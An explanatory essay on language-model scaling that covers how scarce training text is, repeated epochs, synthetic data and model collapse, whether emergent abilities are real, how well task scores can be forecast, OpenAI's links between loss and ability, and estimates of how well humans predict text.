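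Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this private text would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is no better, since ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

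### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a limited supply of text is to train on it for more than one pass, or epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, for between 1 and 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size for four epochs on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

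They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of times they are repeated, which is one less than the number of epochs. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful for training as the unique tokens and their repeats together. The fitted constant R* is about 15. When R is much smaller than R*, repeated tokens are almost as useful as fresh ones. D′ can't exceed about 16 times U, however large R becomes.

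The table applies the formula to a network that needs the equivalent of 35 trillion fresh tokens.

| Epochs | Value of each unique token, in fresh tokens | Unique text needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35 trillion | 35 trillion |
| 2 | 1.97 | 17.8 trillion | 35.6 trillion |
| 4 | 3.72 | 9.4 trillion | 37.6 trillion |
| 16 | 10.5 | 3.3 trillion | 53 trillion |
| 40 | 14.9 | 2.4 trillion | 94 trillion |

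By this estimate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would be plenty for a tenfold GPT-3, and making four passes over 9.4 trillion tokens would add only about 8% to the training computation. The table is somewhat too optimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues also give less weight to parameters beyond the number that best suits the amount of unique text. A model with 1.75 trillion parameters has nearly four times the number that best suits 9.4 trillion tokens.

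The formula also can't describe a loss that gets worse, as it did in some of the paper's runs. Models that made 44 passes over their training data improved at first, and then their loss on held-out text rose.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text loses value much sooner than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts. They trained networks of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. For each size, they also measured how loss falls with fresh text, so they could estimate how much fresh text would give the same loss as a repeated run. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. At 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about 5.5 epochs, compared with about 25 under the formula. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be checked finished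 with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

For a much larger network, the important question is how the cost of repetition changes with size. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, compared with fresh text at equal compute, depends on a single quantity:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R × N ÷ U

Chai and Xiong's formula predicts an extra loss of 0.012 bits per byte for a network of any size that reads 20 tokens per parameter in four passes, because z is then always 0.6. Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison of 8.7-billion-parameter models had almost exactly this z. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives such a model a loss of about 0.74 bits per byte, so their 0.5% is about 0.004 bits per byte, or about a third of the predicted extra loss. Differences in the text or the training method could explain this gap as well as size could.

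Either figure for the harm from repeating text is tolerable. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.87 for the compute-optimal network ten times larger, an improvement of about 0.05 bits per byte. Training four times on a quarter as much text would lose less than a tenth of that improvement by one figure and about a quarter by the other.

The order in which a network rereads text also matters. When Chai and Xiong had networks reread one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the number of repetitions was the same. That is far more than the increase from repetition itself in the previous calculation.

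Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case of fixed text and unlimited compute. They trained on only 200 million tokens, about what *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates a person hears and reads by adulthood. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters lowered the loss at first and then raised it, and a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million.

Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorizing, to about 30 times its usual strength. With this change, the loss fell steadily as networks grew, towards a predicted limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks lowered the loss further. Three networks of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss together than the predicted limit for a single network of any size, and the limit for an unlimited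 number of them was 3.27. Using both larger networks and more of them lowered the predicted limit to a loss that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match.

Some of the damage from repeating text in earlier experiments therefore came from settings that developers had chosen when text was plentiful. Kim and colleagues project that their gains will persist with more text, but a network ten times larger than GPT-3 would need 175,000 times as much text as their 200 million tokens.

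Developers can also add other material or choose text more carefully. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into the training text doubled the effective number of tokens, even for tests in ordinary language. Villalobos and colleagues expected little from choosing text more carefully, since in one experiment it helped less than tripling the data. Patel and Han later estimated that newer collections gave a gain equivalent to 12 times the compute. If that compute is split evenly between model size and text, it means only about 3.5 times the text, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

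### Text written by models

Language models can produce any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is about 46 trillion tokens a year. Training on this text could cause model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output get steadily worse.

Sampling error alone can start a collapse. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of a million, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If the model generates a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, a second model trained only on those sentences never sees the phrase and will probably use it even less. Over many generations of models, rare facts and expressions disappear and the text becomes more uniform.

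*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this by training a sequence of language models, each on text from the ones before. The models tended to collapse when each new batch of synthetic text replaced the old text, but not when the batches accumulated alongside the original human text. This held for models of several sizes and designs. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple statistical model, in which training on synthetic text alone always leads to collapse, and a mixture with human text stays close to the original only if the amount of synthetic text is right.

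Some researchers think synthetic text does serious harm even when mixed with human text, unless its share shrinks almost to nothing. *Position* (2025), a reply to several claims about model collapse, points out that an earlier condition on the share of real text is sufficient to prevent collapse but has not been shown to be necessary. The accumulation experiments support this point, because human text makes up a shrinking share of the data. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, that share is only a tenth after nine generations and keeps falling towards zero.

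Accumulation is also the more realistic case, since a company has no reason to throw away its human text. But a model can avoid collapse and still gain nothing from the extra text. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on different mixtures of human and synthetic text and found that performance fell as the synthetic share rose. Certain short word sequences appeared too often in the synthetic text. The researchers got better results by altering individual tokens in human text, which keeps most of what the person wrote.

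Synthetic text has a clearer advantage where a program can check it. A model can attempt a mathematics problem many times, and a checker can keep only the correct solutions, so the selected text is better than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. They are less sure that the approach will work for ordinary writing, which is much harder to check. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, even this kind of training depends on a great deal of new human work, with hundreds of experts or more writing examples and marking schemes for each skill.

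### What a shortage would do to the loss curve

The Chinchilla formula suggests that a shortage would be hard to notice at first. Suppose the supply of text stops at 15 trillion tokens and a developer trains on each token once. The developer can keep the even split up to 750 billion parameters, which takes 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beyond that, the developer can use more compute only to add parameters. The table uses the corrected constants.

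| Compute | Excess loss if text keeps growing | Excess loss if text stops at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| 6.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| 6.8 × 10²⁸ | 0.020 | 0.035 |

After the first tenfold increase in compute, the shortage of text has raised the loss by only 0.003, because the larger network makes up for most of the missing text. The gap becomes obvious only after one or two more tenfold increases, when the excess loss approaches 0.031, which no number of parameters could remove. On a chart, this would look much like the ordinary flattening near the irreducible loss. The formula leaves out overfitting, which would raise the loss, and repeating the text, which would lower it.

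A company could notice a shortage of text earlier by comparing loss on its training text with loss on held-out text. When a network trains on the same text too many times, training loss keeps falling while held-out loss levels off or rises. Held-out loss did rise in the small experiments with repeated text, but OpenAI's published series gives only held-out losses, by date.

That series doesn't look like the effect of a text shortage. A shortage should slow progress more and more as models grow, but OpenAI's losses barely moved for almost three years and then fell steeply. Part of the flat period also has another possible explanation. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because competition left it little time and it could scale up post-training faster on a smaller model.

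The steep fall doesn't prove that text is still plentiful, because better methods or synthetic text could have made up for a shortage. OpenAI also measured its losses on code. A shortage of ordinary prose might hardly affect those losses, because programs can test the code that models write.

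## Does lower loss bring better performance on tasks?

Lower loss usually comes with better task scores, but the same fall in loss can raise one score slightly, raise another sharply and leave a third unchanged. Loss is an average over every token in a text, while a task score depends on far fewer tokens, and often on the model getting all of them right.

### From loss to scores

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. In the table, the loss per step is the negative logarithm of the accuracy per step.

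| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 85% | 0.16 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the score on the whole task rises from 11% to 60%. When accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, the loss falls by about twice as much, but the score rises only from 0.1% to 3%. On a test of 100 questions, models with 50% and 60% accuracy per step would each most likely score zero. A chart of the scores would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though accuracy per step had been improving throughout.

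The steps of a real task are not independent. A model that writes out its work may catch a mistake, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong.

A score rises slowly when each question needs a single fact, because every fact the model learns adds about one right answer. The score may not rise at all if the loss is falling because the model is improving at something else, such as closing brackets in computer code. A model can also get much better at a skill while its loss barely changes. If the skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

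The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a larger GPT-3 might gain. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal network with ten times GPT-3's parameters has a loss 0.14 lower than GPT-3's. That makes the right token about 15% more probable on average. Over a ten-token answer, this compounds to a factor of four, so a model that had produced the answer 5% of the time would now produce it 20% of the time. This assumes that the probabilities of the answer's tokens rise at the average rate, which can't be determined from the formula.

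### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for tests on which models did no better than chance up to some size, then did much better. Two members of the team sorted all 210 tests in BIG-Bench by hand, using results for GPT-3 and two families of Google models, LaMDA and PaLM.

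| What happened as models grew | Number of BIG-Bench tests |
|---|---|
| Scores rose smoothly | 58 |
| Scores stayed near chance, then rose well above it | 67 |
| Scores stayed near chance for every model | 45 |
| Something else, such as noisy scores or no relation to size | 40 |

Emergence was therefore slightly more common than smooth improvement. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of test showed emergence. Some of the earliest examples came from arithmetic, but a relatively low share of BIG-Bench's arithmetic and mathematics tests showed emergence.

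Wei's list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* includes 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, seven results from individual papers, and twelve techniques that help only large enough models. One of these techniques, chain-of-thought prompting, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. With LaMDA, it began to beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

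The total of 137 is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 51 MMLU subjects, 44 first rose above chance in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next smaller model in that comparison had 7 billion parameters. GPT-3's two largest versions also differ in size by more than a factor of ten. Without testing models in between, we can't tell a gradual rise from a sudden one. The MMLU subjects are parts of one exam, so they hardly count as 51 separate discoveries.

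On at least one task, the lack of improvement up to GPT-3's size was poor evidence that a larger network would also fail. The task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance when given one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was to blame and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, later scored above chance without that change. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, did not score above chance.

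Factors other than size also mattered. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tests where the larger GPT-3 and 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text might explain this, since PaLM's included more languages and more code. They also note that training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group later got it to work with 11 billion.

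Wei and colleagues also checked whether small models were learning anything while their scores stayed flat. On six emergent tests, the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even among models that scored near chance. On the three tests that were multiple-choice, the loss on wrong answers fell too. The two losses diverged only in larger models, where the scores also rose. The smaller models had perhaps learned what an answer looks like without learning which one was correct.

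### Changing the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has L tokens, and the model must get every one right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

where p is the probability of getting one token right. This is the arithmetic of the ten-step task. Loss can fall along a smooth power law while accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up, and a larger L makes the rise sharper.

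Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct, and performance improved steadily instead.

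They also wrote many more test questions, to measure low scores more precisely. Even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. Earlier charts had shown zeros partly because the tests had too few questions.

To look for jumps across BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula from the benchmark's creators:

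emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The score is negative if the highest result comes from a smaller model than the lowest result does. If five models of increasing size get 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 points, their emergence score is 4. If they get 2, 2, 3, 3 and 60, it is 82. The score of 82 depends heavily on tiny changes among the first four models, and Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high score only as a hint of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies BIG-Bench's two proposed indicators as "linearity" and "breakthroughness".

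At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. In Wei and colleagues' hand-sorted list, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent cases. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. On a two-option question, a model that raises the right option's probability from 30% to 49% still scores zero under the second metric, but at 51% it scores a full point. The 92% figure would be more informative if we knew how many of the smoothly improving tests used the same two metrics.

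Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a suitably strict metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of emergence in such networks.

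### Did the jumps really disappear?

A nearly correct answer is often useless to the person asking. If a sum should come to 7,251 and the model writes 7,261, edit distance counts most of the answer as right, but an invoice with that total is wrong. Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergence is still notable because it is hard to predict by extending the curves of smaller models, and because developers train these models only to predict the next word. Using a smooth metric addresses this objection only if it helps forecast the all-or-nothing score.

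Lower loss helps with arithmetic. The number of digits in a sum's answer is known, and a long enough test can measure how often a small model gets each digit right. Few other tasks have a known number of steps.

There is also some evidence that performance can still jump when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three tests that require written answers, using all the metrics BIG-Bench offered for them. They still saw sudden rises, though some of these metrics gave partial credit. But a partial-credit metric can also have sharp steps, and Schaeffer and colleagues count ROUGE-L-Sum, a common one, among the metrics that distort the curve.

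In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another set of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

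This contradicts Schaeffer and colleagues less than it seems to. On a question with four options, a model that can't tell them apart will give the right one a probability of about 25%, however well it predicts ordinary text. A continuous metric can therefore stay flat until the model has learned something relevant to the question. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly concludes that the meaning of a score depends on the task's baseline as well as the metric's mathematical form.

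*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those measures describe a model's text, though, so a sudden change in them does not show that the model suddenly became able to solve problems. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness of emergence as contested.

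Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that most of the famous jumps in task performance don't require a sudden change inside the model. But developers still face the practical difficulty Wei describes, that when every model so far has scored zero on a task, they usually can't tell whether the next one will too.

### When larger models did worse

A model that predicts human text better can also repeat human mistakes more often. If people usually complete a sentence with a popular misconception, a model lowers its loss by giving that misconception a high probability. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. Researchers call this kind of decline in performance with size inverse scaling. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say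 that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

Scores on TruthfulQA did not fall with size in every family of models. On a multiple-choice version, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20% above chance. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier decline, because both the models and the question format were different. The questions had also been selected as ones GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which made the test unusually hard for GPT-3 models.

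Clear inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, was rare in BIG-Bench. Wei and colleagues list only five of the 210 tests as showing it, most of them tests of social bias. One of the five is a version of the bias benchmark BBQ, but they list another version among the tests where performance improved smoothly. The BIG-Bench paper found that bias could increase with size when a question was ambiguous. Larger models had done better on WinoGender, which tests for gender bias about occupations.

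Changes other than size also reduced some of these problems. Larger models could produce more toxic replies, but prompts containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour reduced the toxicity. Larger models were also more likely to memorize passages of their training text, but removing duplicate passages reduced memorization and improved performance. Inverse scaling is therefore a reason to test each ability separately, and weaker evidence that models will remain unable to do a task.

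### How well can researchers forecast scores?

Forecasts of performance are fairly good for averages over many tasks and much worse for single tasks. Owen (2024) found that extrapolating scores across a tenfold increase in compute gave an average error of 6 percentage points for a BIG-Bench aggregate and 18 for individual tasks. An error of 18 points can easily be the difference between a useless system and a useful one. Averaging partly smooths out sudden rises that happen at different model sizes, much as it does in the loss.

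Owen measured prediction errors over only one tenfold increase in compute, but training a compute-optimal network with ten times GPT-3's parameters would take about three such increases from GPT-3.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a way to improve forecasts without training any models. A developer's family of models usually has only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep curve, so they combined results from 77 published base models in 21 families. Some families use compute more efficiently than others, so their scores don't fall on a single curve when plotted against compute, and the researchers needed another measure of scale.

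They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight common benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasized mathematics and code and a third that mainly reflected programming brought the total to about 97%.

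Within each model family, the combined score for general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating this score to the score on a harder task. With many more models along the curve, several supposedly sudden abilities rose smoothly, though steeply. Results from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were enough to predict where the rise would occur.

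The method also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which involves carrying out tasks over many steps. This prediction used results only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. The method could also predict the gains from techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting.

These successes mostly show that scores on easy tests predict scores on hard ones. Predicting what a planned network will do also requires knowing how much its family's general ability improves with compute. In Ruan and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in compute raised the general-ability score by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.13 for OPT, an older family. A forecast that used the wrong rate of improvement would be far off, even if the S-shaped curve were accurate.

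A forecast may also need to account for the length of the prompt. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from both training compute and prompt length. The researchers report that their formula holds across a thousandfold range of compute and a ten-thousandfold range of prompt length. They fitted it on a narrow set of models, versions of Llama 2 extended to accept longer prompts.

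*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported that scores follow a simple function of loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores improved suddenly, got worse, changed direction, were too noisy to fit or had no visible trend.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could change the conclusion. The earlier study had trained models on several collections of text, including C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, C4 and RedPajama models with the same loss got the same score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in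 conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which models looked better.

Small differences in how models are tested can also affect the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction as loss fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. In another case, BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models tested had losses that were too close together. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome some of these difficulties. Their figure of 39% describes how well scaling laws worked in one set of experiments, and it may be too low for larger models that score further above chance.

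Some of the same researchers then trained a small neural network to forecast test scores (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, tested on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, it used the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual words of held-out text. Its average error over the rest of the run was 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped curve fitted to average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss.

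Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different words, and the network could use those differences. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network given only past scores made better forecasts than one also given the average loss. This may partly reflect how Hu and colleagues fed the average into their network, but it suggests that averaging discards much of the information that matters for a particular task.

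The S-shaped curves did especially badly on unfamiliar families of models, with errors about four times as large as on repeats of familiar training runs. Hu and colleagues' network did better, but it forecast the later stages of a run already under way, in models of at most 12 billion parameters. Forecasting what a network ten times larger than GPT-3 will do before anyone trains it is harder.

### The abilities OpenAI links to levels of loss

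Pachocki connects particular losses on OpenAI's code with things its models could do. OpenAI makes a much broader claim about loss and ability in the article where it published its losses.

| Loss | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Show "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
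| about 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking mathematical results |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says more bluntly in a comment quoted by thezvi that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart. The table therefore describes these results in hindsight.

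Independent studies support using loss as a measure of progress. Lourie and colleagues cite three which found that models with the same pretraining loss tended to get the same scores, even if they differed in size and amount of training text. If that holds for OpenAI's models, their losses are a better guide to their abilities than their sizes are. The losses in those studies came from comparable text, though, and the comparison of C4 and RedPajama shows that loss on code can be misleading about other skills.

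OpenAI's best evidence comes from mathematics, because the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year and could compare results over time on the same kind of task. According to Pachocki, results began to arrive one after another once OpenAI moved to the model with a loss of 0.76. But OpenAI doesn't say what else changed along with the base model, such as its post-training.

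Gradual improvement could also produce a sudden run of results. If a proof takes 100 independent steps, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time completes it in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 37%. Models could therefore start solving open problems in quick succession at a loss of 0.76 even if nothing special happens at that level. The exact loss would depend on how long and difficult the proofs are.

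thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models improved at mathematics but doubts that the loss explains it. Almost everything about the models was improving over the same years, so any measure that fell over time would appear to track their abilities. The company's own history gives this objection some force. During the long pause in the loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became much more capable. Large gains in ability clearly did not require a lower loss.

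Chain-of-thought reasoning is also hard to assign to one level. Before GPT-4 was released, Wei and colleagues had reported that it helped Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Pachocki says only that GPT-4 was proficient at it, which is consistent with their finding. But "proficient" is vague, so other readers could place the same ability at a different loss.

A fairer test would give models with equal losses similar post-training, then compare their performance on tasks. The Microsoft model that Suleyman calls MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol would be good candidates, because their losses on OpenAI's code are similar. If one were far better at mathematics, the loss would be a poor guide to that ability. OpenAI could also name an ability, and a test for it, before training a model that reaches a new, lower loss. Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will appear at losses of 0.68 to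 0.70, so almost any impressive new ability could seem to confirm his prediction.

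## How good are people at predicting text?

People can also guess what comes next in a text, so in principle they have a loss too. If researchers could measure it directly, they could mark it on the loss curve and see how large a network must be to reach it. But nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so researchers have had to infer people's loss from simpler games. The results suggest that language models passed people at predicting text while they were still worse at most other tasks.

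### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the best-known of these games in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He wanted to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits per character that even a perfect predictor would need. This is the irreducible loss in different units. His subject read the start of a passage and then guessed the next character, either one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right.

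In one passage of 102 characters, a subject guessed 79 characters correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight. Shannon's main experiment used 100 extracts from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject had seen about 100 characters of the passage, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

To turn guesses into bits, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the whole passage from just the number of guesses each character took. The list of numbers therefore holds the same information as the text, but is easier to compress because most of the numbers are 1.

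The list doesn't show how confident the subject was, so it gives only a range. Suppose that the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. The subject may have been equally unsure at every character, with the same 80-10-10 split each time, which works out at 0.92 bits per character. Or the subject may have been certain of 70% of the characters and torn equally between three options for the other 30%. That would produce the same counts but only 0.48 bits. In general, if qᵢ is the share of characters that take i guesses,

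Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character with about 100 characters of context. His proof of the lower limit assumes an ideal guesser, and a person guesses less well, which pushes the lower limit up. From rough calculations, he judged that the lower limit for an ideal guesser is far enough below the true entropy to more than offset this. His sample was also small, and his upper limit rose from 1.7 to 2.1 bits when the subject knew 14 characters instead of 13, although an extra character should only help.

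### Betting on the next character

Naming the likeliest character and estimating its probability are different tasks, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, got at the probabilities by having people bet. A subject divides some play money among the 27 characters, and the stake on the right one pays 27 for 1. Putting a share p of the money on the right character therefore multiplies the total by 27p. If one unit of money has grown to S after n characters, then

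bits per character = log₂ 27 − (log₂ S) ÷ n

This equals the loss, in bits, of a language model that gave the same probabilities. Someone whose money grows elevenfold per character, on average, scores 1.3 bits.

Betting is hard work, and when Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) tried it online in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, most people gave up before finishing. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) adds that people are probably not aware of their own probabilities, so their bets may not reflect what they know.

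Ren and colleagues used Shannon's game to collect 172,954 predictions from 683 people, with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that small samples tend to give estimates that are too low, because they miss rare surprises. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 may therefore be too low and overstate how well people predict text.

| Experiment | People | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, about 100 characters of context | 1 | between 0.6 and 1.3 |
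| Cover and King, Jefferson biography | 12 | 1.29 to 1.90 |
| Cover and King, psychology book | 2 | 1.26 and 1.30 |
| Ren and colleagues, everyone, 70th character | 683 | at most 1.41 |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions, extrapolated to unlimited context | not stated | at most 1.22 |

In the 1990s people still predicted text much better than machines, and Kontoyiannis opened a paper by asking why. In 2019 Ren and colleagues cited a neural network that scored 1.08 bits on Wikipedia text with the same 27 characters. They noted that the network could use several hundred characters of context, while their own subjects had much less.

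Context accounts for some of the models' lead. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how well four models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters predicted web text. With 100 characters of context, the models were within Shannon's range. They kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, far more than people have been tested with.

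### Gwern's estimate of the gap

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen estimated how much compute a network like GPT-3 would need to predict text as well as a person. The calculation is in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, and uses the compute law from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern assumed that a person's loss was half of that, about 0.86, and solved for C, getting 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Gwern put the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020, and called the extrapolation irresponsible.

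The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed factor of two. Because the exponent is so small, the compute needed is the ratio of the two losses raised to the power 20.8.

| GPT-3's loss divided by a person's | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7 times |
| 1.25 | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 4,700 times |
| 2 | 1.9 million times |
| 3 | 9 billion times |

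Even rounding matters. Exactly half of GPT-3's loss is 0.867, and cutting this to 0.86 raises the answer from 1.9 million to 2.2 million.

Gwern had little evidence for the factor of two. One comparison was on the One Billion Word benchmark, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43 and people supposedly had 12. The corresponding losses are 3.76 and 2.48, a ratio of only 1.5, even though GPT-2 is older than GPT-3.

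The evidence for the human figure of 12 is also very weak. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure to a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences sounded but did not predict any text. The 2017 researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of some early language models, then extended it far beyond those models to the rating for human sentences.

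Gwern's other comparison used LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word from its broader context. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 with no examples and 1.92 with a few. OpenAI had claimed, without giving a source, that human perplexity was 1 to 2, so GPT-3 with a few examples was already in that range.

The formula also has no lower limit on loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts that limit, the irreducible loss, at 1.82 and GPT-3's loss at 2.01, so a person's loss could be at most about 10% lower than GPT-3's. The text and tokenizer were different, but people could have half of GPT-3's loss only if 1.82 were far too high.

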